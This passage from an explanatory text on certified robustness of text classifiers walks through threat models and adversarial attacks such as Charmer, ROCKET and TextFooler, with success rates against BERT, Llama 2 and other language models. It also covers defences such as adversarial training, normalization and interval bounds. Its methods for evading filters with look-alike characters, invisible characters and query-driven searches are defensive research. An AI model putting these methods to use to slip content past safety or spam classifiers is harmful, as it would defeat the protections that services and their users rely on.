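Let p be the true flip rate among urgent messages with typical errors. If the service tests n such messages, drawn independently, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)^n. If none flip, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05, which is about 3/n. With no flips in 3,000 messages, the service can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. With only 100 messages, the lowest bound it can get is about 3%.

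The national message service could accept a flip rate of 1 in 9,000. To show by sampling that it meets this rate, it would need about 27,000 urgent messages without a single flip, which is 90 days of its urgent traffic. If one message flipped, it would need about 43,000 in total. This is a lot of work, but a large service could do it without changing its classifier or knowing how the classifier works.

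Certificates can be much stricter than protection against ordinary typing errors requires. Suppose the classifier gives a different label to only one of the 1,510 texts one edit away from the chest-pain message, "severe chest pain since qoon". Then no certificate of radius 1 is possible, even though a patient is very unlikely to type that text because Q is far from N on the keyboard.

A certificate is sufficient protection only if the typing errors stay within its radius, which is less likely for longer messages. If a patient mistypes 1% of characters, independently, and each slip is one edit, the 28-character message has at most one error in 97% of cases, but a 500-character message does in only 4%. A certificate of radius 1 would therefore rarely cover the longer message as the patient actually sent it.

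The weakness of sampling is that its results depend on the choice of sample. Gourabathina and colleagues added typos and extra spaces partly to imitate patients with limited English or little experience with technology. If these patients make more errors than others, an average over all patients will understate their risk, and the service should test their messages separately. Repeated misspellings also break the assumption that errors in different messages are independent. If "amoxacilin" causes a flip, it can do so in hundreds of messages in the same week.

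The most reliable samples come from real messages. A service can take urgent messages that arrived with errors, have staff type corrected copies, and compare the classifier's labels for the two versions. Researchers have also asked volunteers to retype questions without fixing their mistakes, which is an easy way to collect natural errors. Making a thousand misspelt copies of one message is even easier, but this measures the risk only for that message.

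A large service that samples well has little need for certificates against ordinary typing errors. A small clinic that receives five urgent messages a day would take almost 15 years to collect 27,000, so it would have to rely on other clinics' data or on invented messages. A certificate doesn't require collecting these messages, because it applies to one message at a time and does not depend on assumptions about how people type. Sampling also doesn't protect against a sender who chooses the errors on purpose.

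## What can someone who chooses the edits achieve?

Suppose the clinic's classifier labels 15 of the 1,510 texts one character edit away from "severe chest pain since noon" as ROUTINE. If a random typing error is equally likely to produce any of the 1,510 texts, it changes the label about 1% of the time, but someone who knows one of the 15 can choose that edit and change the label every time.

Finding a neighbour that changes the label isn't hard if the classifier answers unlimited queries. Someone who tries neighbours at random, without repeats, needs 94 attempts on average and has a 64% chance of succeeding within 100. Even if only one neighbour changed the label, the average would be about 755 attempts, which is little work for a program.

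A low flip rate under random typing errors doesn't show how many messages are vulnerable to chosen edits. Suppose two classifiers each label the same 1,000 messages correctly, and each message has 1,510 neighbours. If 15 neighbours of every message change the first classifier's label, random errors succeed about 1% of the time, but chosen edits succeed on all 1,000 messages, so robust accuracy is zero. If the second classifier has 302 such neighbours for each of 50 messages and none for the other 950, chosen edits succeed on only 5% of the messages, but random errors still succeed 1% of the time, so a test with random errors could not distinguish the two classifiers.

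### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

How much an attacker can achieve depends on the threat model. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) divide the threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and possible actions, and the order in which attacker and defender move. For text, describing the possible actions means stating which edits the attacker may make, how many, and whether the edited text must stay readable.

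A person who sends phishing mail wants the filter to label it legitimate. A sender who wants any phishing message delivered has far more freedom than one who needs a particular message delivered. With three or more labels, it also matters whether the attacker needs a specific wrong label. For example, someone who wants an urgent message to wait until Monday gains nothing if the classifier moves it from URGENT to a label for messages that must be answered within the hour.

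Researchers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) defines white-box as full access to the model's parameters, gray-box as partial knowledge, and black-box as the ability only to send queries. A black-box attacker who sees the model's score can tell that an edit helped if the score falls from 0.81 to 0.74, while one who sees only the label can't tell until the label changes. The phishing sender usually sees only the label, by checking whether test messages reach an inbox.

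The budget limits both edits and queries. A sender who needs 1,000 test messages to get one through may lose the account first.

Readability is harder to measure. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks meant to produce text that looks the same as the original from those meant to produce text with the same meaning. It also lists four groups of constraints that researchers impose on the edited text. Edit distance measures only one of these, heavy overlap with the original. The other three require the text to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, or avoid arousing suspicion.

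A service can collect examples of a known attack and train its classifier on them. Certificates are meant for the harder case where attackers can study the finished classifier and then adapt, so the service has to prepare for every edit the threat model allows.

### Kinds of deliberate edit

The table applies the main kinds of edit to the clinic's message and counts them in both units.

| Edit | Example | Character edits | Word edits |
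|---|---|---|---|
| Character changed, added or removed | "chest" becomes "chesr" | 1 | 1 |
| Look-alike character | the Latin "a" in "pain" becomes a Cyrillic "а" | 1 | 1 |
| Invisible character | a zero-width space inside "pain" | 1 | 1 |
| Near-synonym | "severe" becomes "intense" | 5 | 1 |
| Inserted words | "thank you" at the end | 10 | 2 |

A certificate of radius 1 in characters could cover only the first three edits, while one of radius 1 in words could cover all five except the added "thank you".

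A certificate covers only edits that use the alphabet it assumes. A proof limited to lower-case letters and the space doesn't cover replacing a letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same to a patient or nurse. The count of 1,510 neighbours used those 27 symbols, but Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters in the world's writing systems, has more than 150,000. With an alphabet of 150,000 symbols, the clinic's message has about 8.5 million neighbours at one edit. A service can convert or remove many look-alike and invisible characters before classification, and its certificate then needs to cover only the characters that remain.

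An attack can also succeed by inserting only a few words. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an attack program called Clare got a message from a spam dataset past an undefended classifier by inserting two words.

### How a search finds the right edit

Most published attacks first find the parts of the text that most affect the score, then try edits there. Suppose an attacker removes each word of the clinic's message in turn and notes the score for URGENT, which starts at 0.81. The score falls to 0.80 without "since" and to 0.52 without "pain". The attacker therefore starts with edits to "pain" and doesn't use queries on "since".

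Three older attacks use different edits and need different levels of access to the model. HotFlip (2017) uses gradients, the rates at which a score changes as the numbers in an embedding change, to estimate the effect of many replacements without running the model on each one. The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate these gradients. DeepWordBug (2018) queries the model to find influential words and puts a random typo into each. TextFooler (2020) replaces influential words with near-synonyms and rejects any that change the meaning too much according to an automatic measure.

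A more recent method, Charmer, chooses both the position and the character. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, describe a search that works in rounds. For the clinic's message, one round would go as follows:

1. The program puts a test character into each of the 57 possible positions (28 characters and 29 gaps) and records how the scores change. This takes 57 queries.
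2. It keeps the 20 positions with the largest effect. At each one it tries all 27 symbols and a deletion, which takes 560 queries.
3. It keeps the text with the smallest margin for the correct label. If the label has changed, it stops. Otherwise it starts another round from this text.

One round takes 617 queries, so random guessing would be quicker when 15 of the 1,510 neighbours work. The method becomes useful when no single edit is enough, because two rounds take about 1,240 queries, while about 1.1 million texts lie two edits away. However, the program never returns to texts it discarded, so it can miss two edits that work only in combination.

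### Success rates when the attacker sees scores

The usual measure is the attack success rate. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) defines it as the share of texts the classifier originally labelled correctly that the attack causes it to label wrongly.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues ran Charmer and several older attacks on the same classifiers. The table shows success rates, with the average number of character edits in brackets. BERT is an early language model that researchers still often use for such tests, and Llama 2-Chat 7B is a chatbot model from 2023. On Llama, the team used a faster version of Charmer that tries fewer positions.

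| Classifier and task | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, topics of news items | 60.5% (11.8) | 79.0% (53.2) | 98.5% (3.7) |
| BERT, sentiment of film reviews | 81.4% (3.7) | 95.2% (17.2) | 100% (1.5) |
| Llama 2, sentiment of film reviews | 50.8% (5.2) | 85.8% (20.9) | 95.5% (2.6) |

TextFooler's edit counts are high partly because replacing one word can change many characters. Charmer's edit counts are low enough to matter for certificates. With one character edit, Charmer changed BERT's answer on 64% of the film reviews that BERT had labelled correctly. BERT's accuracy on the unedited reviews was 92.4%, so its robust accuracy at one edit was at most about 33%.

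This rate doesn't generalize to other tasks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' accuracy figures for their small news classifier imply that a single edit could change the label of about 17% of the items it had classified correctly. The film reviews average only about 106 characters, so one damaged word can remove most of the evidence for the right label.

Some successful edits may also change what a human reader understands. Changing one letter turns "not" into "now", and a classifier that changes its answer in response hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The problem is better documented for attacks that replace words with synonyms. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* summarises a 2020 study of two leading synonym attacks, which found that the new texts often had a different meaning and that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors.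 Success rates for word replacement therefore overstate how often a classifier fails on a text that keeps its original meaning.

### Success rates when the attacker sees only labels

The attackers in the table above could see the classifier's scores and make as many queries as they needed. *PivotAttack* (2026) reports a test with tighter limits on the attacker, who replaces words, sees only labels and has 100 queries per text. The targets included Qwen and Gemma language models, although the test left out texts that such models refused to answer. Against one target, success rates ranged from 12.9% on Yelp reviews to 51.5% on a set of film reviews. The successful attacks changed about one word in 60 in the Yelp reviews and one in 17 in the film reviews.

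Those tasks have few real attackers, since hardly anyone benefits when a classifier misjudges a film review. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) therefore assembled ten datasets from tasks that people have reasons to attack, such as detecting spam, hate speech and fake reviews. They trained BERT on each dataset and ran attacks that used only the model's predicted labels. They also wrote their own attack, ROCKET, which imitates how ordinary users get past filters. It makes simple character edits and adds words, regardless of whether readers would notice the changes.

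| Task | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | ROCKET | Average queries by ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 60 |
| Spam (Enron) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 57 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 7.2% | 300 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 10.4% | 85.4% | 72.4% | 19 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 12.5% | 57.6% | 64.2% | 79 |
| Computer-written reviews | 18.2% | 68.8% | 97.2% | 37 |

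The differences between tasks are much larger than most differences between attacks. Small edits almost never got spam past the filter, but they often hid hate speech. Chen and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the lack of scores and to distinctive features in some of the data, which let BERT label more than 99% of the spam test texts correctly. Length probably matters too. Messages in the SpamAssassin set average 228 words and articles in the LUN set 270, so many clues remain after a few edits, while a tweet may contain only one abusive word.

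Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate whether the altered texts kept their harmful meaning, on a scale where 2 means that all of them did. For toxic messages, ROCKET scored 1.98 and TextFooler 0.87. BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words, scored only 0.35. It changed the classifier's answer on 56.8% of hateful tweets, but many of the altered tweets would have been useless to someone trying to insult a person.

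All this evidence comes from BERT, an old model, but newer models aren't necessarily safe from character edits. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* found that even random insertions, deletions and swaps easily misled large language models on simple classification tasks. None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026, so a service that uses one would need its own measurements.

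### Would a real attacker make small edits?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on small perturbations has little to do with security. They start from what attackers in real cases can do, and distinguish five situations:

- The attacker receives a given input and must make changes that nobody can detect.
- The attacker receives a given input and may change it visibly, as long as its content survives.
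- The attacker may create any input that doesn't look suspicious.
- The attacker may create any input that carries a certain content, such as an advertisement.
- The attacker may create any input at all.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make undetectable changes and found no compelling example. Spam belongs to the fourth situation. A spammer has no original message that the new one must resemble, and can write from scratch until something gets through. Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised work on images, and they exempted an earlier study of spam filters because it gave a realistic reason for limiting the number of changes.

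An attacker may have an easier option than making small changes to the input. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, without needing the stickers that researchers had worried would make the car misread it. Similarly, if a clinic uses a classifier to sort messages by urgency, a patient who wants to jump the queue can type "chest pain" instead of looking for a misspelling of "please renew my prescription" that fools the classifier.

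Chen and colleagues apply the argument to text. A person who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, and doesn't care whether the result looks odd. Chen and colleagues therefore rank success, preserved meaning and few queries above small changes and good grammar. They still give quality some weight, because readers respond more to fluent spam and fake news.

The objection has become stronger since 2022. Chen and colleagues thought attackers were unlikely to paraphrase whole sentences because this required a special model, but now anyone can ask a chatbot to do it. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), language models wrote adversarial texts and another model checked that the meaning stayed similar. The attacks targeted GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which were used as classifiers on tasks that included spam detection, and a notable share of attempts succeeded without any revision.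 *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) tested six deep-learning filters on AI-written paragraphs as well as on changed characters, words and sentences.

A certificate offers little protection against complete rewriting. A filter may correctly label a phishing message and certify that label at radius 3, but a complete rewrite of the message lies far outside that radius, and the filter may label the new version legitimate.

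### When the limit is real

Some attackers do need to stay close to an existing text, most clearly when they have to get a particular message through. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* gives the example of a false warning that radioactive dust is approaching after a fire in a Ukrainian power plant. A platform that has seen the message before will probably block it, so the sender replaces "approaching" with "coming", which takes one word edit or seven character edits. The platform already has the original text, and if it certifies that text at radius 1 in words, it knows that its classifier will give the altered copy the same label.

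An attacker may also control only part of the text. For example, a customer might fill in a 20-character name field in a message that a company's software otherwise writes. Filling the empty field can take 20 character edits, so a certificate of radius 1 or 2 would not cover this attack. Small edit distances describe this attacker well only if the field is very short.

A phishing message has to contain a working link, and one wrong character in the address could send the victim to a different site. But the attacker can rewrite everything around the link, and can often register another address.

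A threat must be legible to affect the victim, but this is a weak limit on edits because people can read badly damaged text. ROCKET made heavier changes than the other attacks, yet its altered messages almost always kept their toxic meaning. Legibility keeps the number of edits low only when the message is short or the attacker also needs it to look professional.

Attackers may keep their edits small more often because it is convenient than because they have to. Someone posting abuse in the middle of an argument will probably change a letter or two and try again rather than plan a new text, and will stop making small edits once they no longer work.

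The table lists which edits are plausible in the six uses discussed earlier and in blocking known false stories. Its entries are judgements about typical services.

| Use | Who might choose the edits | Plausible edits | Does a small edit distance describe the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting patients' messages | rarely anyone, since a patient can simply report worse symptoms | accidental typing errors | only for accidents |
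| Coding clinical reports | a dishonest insider | a changed measurement or diagnosis | poorly, because the edit changes the facts |
| Detecting self-harm risk | a user who doesn't want an alert | altered spellings, indirect wording | partly |
| Filtering phishing and spam | the sender | complete rewriting, text inside images | poorly |
| Moderating threats and abuse | the person posting | altered letters in a few words, added words | fairly well for short posts, until the person rephrases |
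| Blocking copies of a known false story | accounts that spread it | near-synonyms, look-alike characters, a few added words | well |
| Screening a language model's prompts | the user | free rewriting, over many attempts | poorly |

Only the language model has to interpret a prompt, so the person writing it doesn't have to make it legible to anyone else.

Where attackers do start with small edits, a certificate can still make evasion harder. If a platform certifies the false story at a radius of two word edits, a copy needs at least three to get a different label. Making three edits to one copy takes little effort, but thousands of people who forward the story without thinking about filters won't do it. Gilmer and colleagues make a comparable point about malware detectors, which can be useful despite their errors if they rely on features that are hard for an attacker to change.

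## Why might testing and ordinary defences not be enough?

The clinic could hire someone to attack its classifier, count the messages whose labels don't change and repair whatever fails. A single edit that changes a message's label proves that the message is vulnerable. But a search that finds no such edit doesn't prove that the message is safe, because it may have missed one.

### Two bounds on robust accuracy

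Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 urgent messages with a limit of two character edits. An attack program searches for edits that change correct labels, and a certification method tries to prove that none exist. These results are invented:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong before any edit | 50 |
| The attack finds an edit that changes the label | 150 |
| The attack finds no such edit, and the method finds no proof | 250 |
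| The method proves that no edit within the limit changes the label | 550 |

Robust accuracy is at most 80%, because 200 of the 1,000 messages certainly fail, and at least 55%, because 550 certainly don't. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes accuracy under attack as an upper bound on robust accuracy that may be loose, and certified accuracy as a lower bound that may be too cautious.

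Any number of the 250 undecided messages, from none to all, could be vulnerable. If a second attack program broke 100 of them, the upper bound would fall to 70% even though the classifier had not changed. A better method of proof could likewise raise the lower bound.

A classifier can look safer than it is when it is tested with a weak attack. The opposite error, caused by a weak method of proof, is easier for a clinic to tolerate, although the clinic might then reject a good classifier or pay for protection it doesn't need.

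### How much can an attack miss?

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how loose the upper bound can be. They trained small neural networks to classify film reviews character by character. The attacker could replace up to three characters, each with one particular neighbour on the keyboard. This left few enough variants that they could check them all and compare the results with those from HotFlip, the attack that uses gradients to choose edits.

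| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy with every variant checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| With HotFlip's edits added | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Designed to make proofs possible | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

A tester who relied on HotFlip would have ranked the third network slightly above the fourth, but the third network's true robust accuracy was 47 points lower. For example, HotFlip failed to find that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" switched a review's classification from negative to positive.

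The gap was much smaller in the other experiments. For reviews with replaced synonyms, the network trained against HotFlip scored 76.8% under attack and 74.6% in the full check. For news items with up to two changed characters, the figures were 85.5% and 81.6%. HotFlip is an old attack, and a newer one such as Charmer would presumably find more failures. But a tester can't tell how many failures remain without a full check or a proof.

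### Why not check every neighbour?

A full check gives the exact robust accuracy and works with any classifier. For a single message, it also serves as a certificate. It is practical for single-character edits. If the clinic's classifier can process 1,000 texts a second, it can classify all 1,510 neighbours of the chest-pain message in about a second and a half.

For one five-word message, there are about 1.1 million texts to check at two edits, which takes 18 minutes. At three edits, there are about half a billion, which takes nearly six days.

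The number grows so fast because every edit can go in many places. A text of n characters has about 2n positions for an edit (the characters and the gaps between them), with about q choices at each, where q is the size of the alphabet. Going from k − 1 edits to k therefore multiplies the number of texts by roughly 2nq/k, since the order of the edits rarely matters. For the clinic's message, these factors are about 1,500, 750 and 500 for the first three edits. A message of 500 characters would have more than three trillion neighbours within three edits, and checking them would take about a century.

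Checking every possible altered text becomes impractical as the number of allowed edits grows, even if each character has only a few possible replacements. In the film-review experiment, the longest text had 205 characters that could change, each in one way. Checking the original and every altered version took 206 runs of the network for up to one edit, 21,116 for up to two and 1,436,026 for up to three. The longest news item had 721 such characters and would have needed about 62 million runs for up to three edits, so the researchers stopped at two. The method of proof in the same study needs only two runs, however many edits are allowed.

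Several computers can share the work, and a check can stop at the first edit that changes the label. But a safe message has no such edit, so confirming that it is safe always takes the full number of runs.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a program alters texts during training to try to make the classifier mislabel them, then adds them to the training data with their correct labels. As the classifier improves, the program attacks it again and replaces the old examples with new ones.

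Training a classifier against an attack can help a lot. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT against Charmer's single-character edits to film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from 64% to 20%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. The upper bound on robust accuracy at one edit therefore rose from about 33% to about 69%. The training did not help against TextFooler, which replaces whole words and still succeeded on 95% of the reviews. Training against another word-replacement attack reduced TextFooler's success rate to 71%, but clean accuracy fell to 80.9% and the classifier became slightly more vulnerable to character edits.

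Training a classifier against one typo attack may not help against another. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, against a typo attack called DeepWordBug. Its accuracy under that attack rose from 23.5% to 44.7%, but its accuracy under a different typo attack barely changed, going from 59.0% to 58.3%. Accuracy under TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, rose by 11 points even though the training had included no synonyms, so the benefits of adversarial training can extend to other attacks but are hard to predict.

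Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, tested this more broadly. They damaged text in ten ways, such as removing vowels, inserting symbols into words, shuffling letters and using look-alike characters. They trained RoBERTa on damaged text and tested it on three tasks, including detecting toxic comments. When the training and test texts had the same kind of damage, scores rose by 12 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the task. When the training covered every kind except the one in the test, scores rose by 4 to 10 points. Training on a single different kind raised scores by 1 to 7 points, and some combinations lowered them.

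Eger and Benz consider the figures for training on matching damage unrealistic, because a defender would have to know the attack in advance. The results from training on a wide mixture are a better guide to what a service can expect, and a gain of 4 to 10 points against an unfamiliar kind of damage is still useful. But their program damaged words at random, so the figures don't measure protection against an attacker who searches for the worst edit.

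*CERT-ED* (Huang et al.) cites both studies as evidence that later attacks routinely break earlier defences, and as a reason to want certificates. That claim is slightly stronger than the results support. Adversarial training usually left the classifiers better protected, and in the film-review experiment it raised true robust accuracy from 10.3% to 25.8%. But a service would overestimate its protection if it relied on the 74.9% measured under the attack used in training.

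### Spelling correction

A service can also run a spelling corrector on text before classifying it, so that "pian" becomes "pain". Jones and colleagues tested this with BERT on six tasks, such as judging film reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The attacker could make one typo in every word but could not change the word's first or last letter.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a simple attack | Robust accuracy |
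|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | not known |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | not known |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | not known |
| BERT with a robust encoding | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The corrector helped more than training with random typos, but the system still classified only 35.3% of texts correctly under attack. The attack tried a tiny fraction of the possible typos, so true robust accuracy is probably well below that.

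A corrector can choose the wrong word. "Pian" could also be a misspelling of "plan", and a confident wrong correction may do more damage than the typo. A corrector that looks at words one at a time also has no basis for changing a typo that produces another real word, such as "now" for "not".

Sperduti and Moreo explain that correction can't solve the problem even in principle, because some words have no single standard form ("labor" and "labour" are both correct) and unusual spellings can carry useful information about a writer's dialect. For a clinic, the danger is probably greatest with rare words, since a corrector whose vocabulary lacks a new drug's name may replace it with a common word.

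### Giving many spellings one code

The robust encoding in the last row of the table replaces every word with a code that many spellings share, rather than trying to recover the intended word. Jones and colleagues started with 100,000 frequent English words and divided them into groups with one code each. A misspelt word gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. A string that resembles no known word gets a code for "unknown". The classifier receives only the codes, so swapping one spelling for another with the same code can't change its output.

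Choosing the groups is hard. "Pian" can come from "pain" by swapping two letters or from "plan" by replacing one. If the two words have different codes and "plan" is more frequent, "pian" gets the code for "plan", so a patient's typo can still hide the word "pain" from the classifier. Giving both words the same code prevents this, but the classifier then can't distinguish "pain" from "plan" even when the patient spells them correctly. Jones and colleagues call resistance to typos stability and the ability to distinguish words fidelity. Their program starts with every word in its own group and merges groups as long as a weighted sum of stability and fidelity improves.

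This design let the researchers calculate robust accuracy exactly. For each word in a text, a program lists the codes that the permitted typos can produce. If every word has only one possible code, the classifier receives the same input for all misspelt versions of the text, so it needs to run only once. This was true of 66% of film reviews and 25% of the texts in the least favourable dataset. When a text had several possible sequences of codes, the program checked them all, and most texts had fewer than nine. Checking every misspelt version instead would have been infeasible, because an average film review has about 10^97 of them under the same rules.

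This encoding lowered clean accuracy by ten points, and the loss applies to all of a service's messages, including correctly spelt ones. A clinic with few typos and no attackers would be worse off using it.

The guarantee also depends on rules that people don't follow. A patient who types "evere" for "severe" has already broken the one about first letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker breaks the rules too, by running Charmer on film reviews and lifting one restriction at a time. These are the attack success rates:

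| Permitted edits | Typo corrector | Robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters in the middle of longer words, one edit per word | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| The same, and last letters | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| The same as the first row, and first letters | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| The same as the first row, and other characters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| No restrictions | 100% | 100% |

The encoding protected against the edits its guarantee covered and almost no others. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that such defences give a false impression of robustness and that adversarial training is more promising. Their results support this for character edits without these restrictions, although their own adversarially trained classifier still failed on a fifth of the reviews at a single edit. The table is also a warning about certificates, because a correct proof can be nearly useless if it covers the wrong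 set of edits.

### Normalization as a guarantee

Normalization converts different ways of writing the same text into one standard form before classification. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested it on a Polish safety classifier that marks text as hateful, vulgar, sexual, criminal or related to self-harm. Their program replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, removes spaces inserted within words, shortens runs of repeated characters and turns digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged. The classifier does not need to be retrained.

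Researchers disguised 520 harmful prompts in six ways. On average, the disguises changed 8.7% of the classifier's predictions without normalization and 3.0% with it. Normalization cut the rate from 5.5% to zero for look-alike characters and from 14.6% to 3.0% for repeated characters, but a heavy combination of disguises still changed 7.8% of predictions. Each prompt has five predictions, one per category, so the share of prompts with at least one change may be higher than these rates.

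Górski and colleagues point out that they generated the disguises themselves, and that the program partly reverses changes they had chosen. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how well the program would work against an attacker who knows it and looks for a change it doesn't reverse.

The zero for look-alike characters is backed by a proof, which is stronger than a test. If N(x′) = N(x), where N(x) is the normalized form of a text x and x′ is an edited version of x, the classifier receives the same string for both. A classifier without random elements must then return the same label. This holds for any such classifier and any number of edits.

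The chest-pain message contains 16 letters with a Cyrillic look-alike (every a, c, e, i, o, p and s), so it can be written in 2^16 = 65,536 ways that look the same to a nurse. Replacing all of these letters takes 16 character edits, far more than certificates for character edits usually cover. A table with seven entries can convert every version back to the original text, which takes almost no computing time.

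The table doesn't protect against look-alikes it doesn't list, so someone has to maintain it. Normalization can also destroy information, as the encoding does when it merges "pain" with "plan". A rule that turns the digit 5 into the letter s would corrupt "5 mg" unless it made an exception for numbers. Rules that merge only different encodings of the same visible letter are safe for most English-language services, but rules that merge different words need the same caution as any other loss of accuracy.

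The clinic should therefore normalize first and look for certificates afterwards, for changes such as "pian" for "pain" that normalization leaves in place.

### The case for defences without proofs

People who prefer adversarial training and filters can reply that certificates protect against the wrong changes. Adversarial training can use generated examples with slang, added sentences or complete rewriting, which need not stay within a small edit distance. If people who post abuse can rephrase it, a modest improvement against many kinds of change may help a platform more than a perfect guarantee for two edits.

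A service that needs proofs may also have to use a weaker model. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues studied networks with only a few layers and expected their bounds to be looser for deeper ones. Certified accuracy can also be too low to be of much use. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reached 13.93% on news items for two character edits. The classifiers in *CERT-ED* did better, losing between 0.2 and 5.2 points of clean accuracy, with a median certified radius of between two and eight words, depending on the dataset.

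Defences without proofs are also easier to update. A mail provider can collect the phishing messages that got through in the morning and retrain its filter by the evening. This works well when one missed message does little harm, but the update comes too late if the first miss is disastrous, as it could be when someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon.

For film reviews, the better choice of network depends on how well attackers search for damaging edits. The network trained against HotFlip classified 79.0% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 74.2% for the network designed for proofs. If attackers searched only as well as HotFlip, the HotFlip-trained network would be more accurate even if they had altered every review, with 74.9% correct against 73.1%. If attackers always found the worst edit, the HotFlip-trained network would classify only 25.8% of altered reviews correctly,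 and the network designed for proofs would be more accurate overall once more than about 9% of reviews had been altered. Below that share, a proof would be worth the loss of accuracy only if failures under attack did more harm than ordinary mistakes.

A proof can help when the service can specify the dangerous edits in advance, the sender has a reason to stay within them, and they produce too many variants to check. The service also needs a method that can certify a good share of its texts. A proof adds nothing if normalization already merges the variants or a program can check them all, and it is of little use against a sender who can rewrite the whole text.

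The false warning about radioactive dust meets the first three of these conditions. People who forward it mostly keep its wording, and normalization can't safely merge "approaching" with every word that might replace it. If the warning has ten words and the vocabulary has 50,265, about a million versions are one word edit away and about 500 billion are two edits away. The platform could check all the one-edit versions in an afternoon, but only a proof could cover the two-edit versions.

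## How is a certificate computed?

The platform that wants to block the false warning about radioactive dust can't run its classifier on 500 billion altered versions. Instead, it can compute a certificate by calculating a limit on how far the classifier's scores can move. If the label still has the highest score at that limit, no altered version within the radius can change it.

Researchers compute such limits in three main ways. Interval bounds track the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Sensitivity bounds limit how much a single edit can change the margin. In random deletion, the classifier votes on many copies of the text with words randomly removed, so an edited word is often missing from a copy. The numbers for the clinic's classifier below are invented, but the calculations are the same in real systems.

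### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation starts with a list of permitted replacements for each word. Jia and colleagues applied it to text in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues also applied it to text that year.

Suppose the clinic wants proof that the network will still label its message URGENT if "intense" or "acute" replaces "severe". To keep the arithmetic short, assume the network reads only this word and represents it as two numbers.

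| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| severe | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| intense | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| acute | 0.8 | 0.3 |

1. The program finds the range of each number. The first lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and the second between 0.3 and 0.6. Together these ranges form a box that contains all three words, along with many points that belong to no word.
2. The first layer of the network is linear, which means it computes weighted sums. Let these be a = 2 × first − second, and b = 2 × second − first. The lowest possible a combines the lowest first number with the highest second number, 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0, and the highest is 2 × 1.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. In the same way, b lies between −0.4 and 0.4.
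3. The next layer is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The program applies it to both ends of each range, so a stays between 1.0 and 1.7, and b now lies between 0 and 0.4.
4. Let the score for URGENT be a and the score for ROUTINE be 2b. URGENT then scores at least 1.0 and ROUTINE at most 0.8, so none of the permitted words can change the label.

If W⁺ holds the positive weights of a linear layer, W⁻ the negative ones and c the constants that the layer adds, then inputs between l and u give outputs between W⁺l + W⁻u + c and W⁺u + W⁻l + c.

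The guaranteed margin of 0.2 is cautious, since the smallest margin that any of the three words produces is 0.6, for "intense". The calculation's worst case is the corner of the box where the first number is 0.8 and the second is 0.6, but no permitted word is there.

Further layers add to the error because the calculation treats a and b as independent, although both come from the same word. In an extreme case, a later layer might subtract a from itself, which always gives zero, but the interval rule gives a range from −0.7 to 0.7.

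Interval bounds therefore work best for networks with few layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. Jia and colleagues found that the bounds became much tighter when they trained the network to minimise the worst-case error that the intervals allow.

### Why intervals need short lists and a fixed length

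If the clinic wanted to allow any word in place of "severe", and the two numbers ranged from −1 to 1 across the vocabulary, the same steps would give a score of at least 0 for URGENT and at most 6 for ROUTINE. Because 0 is less than 6, these bounds don't prove that URGENT would always score higher.

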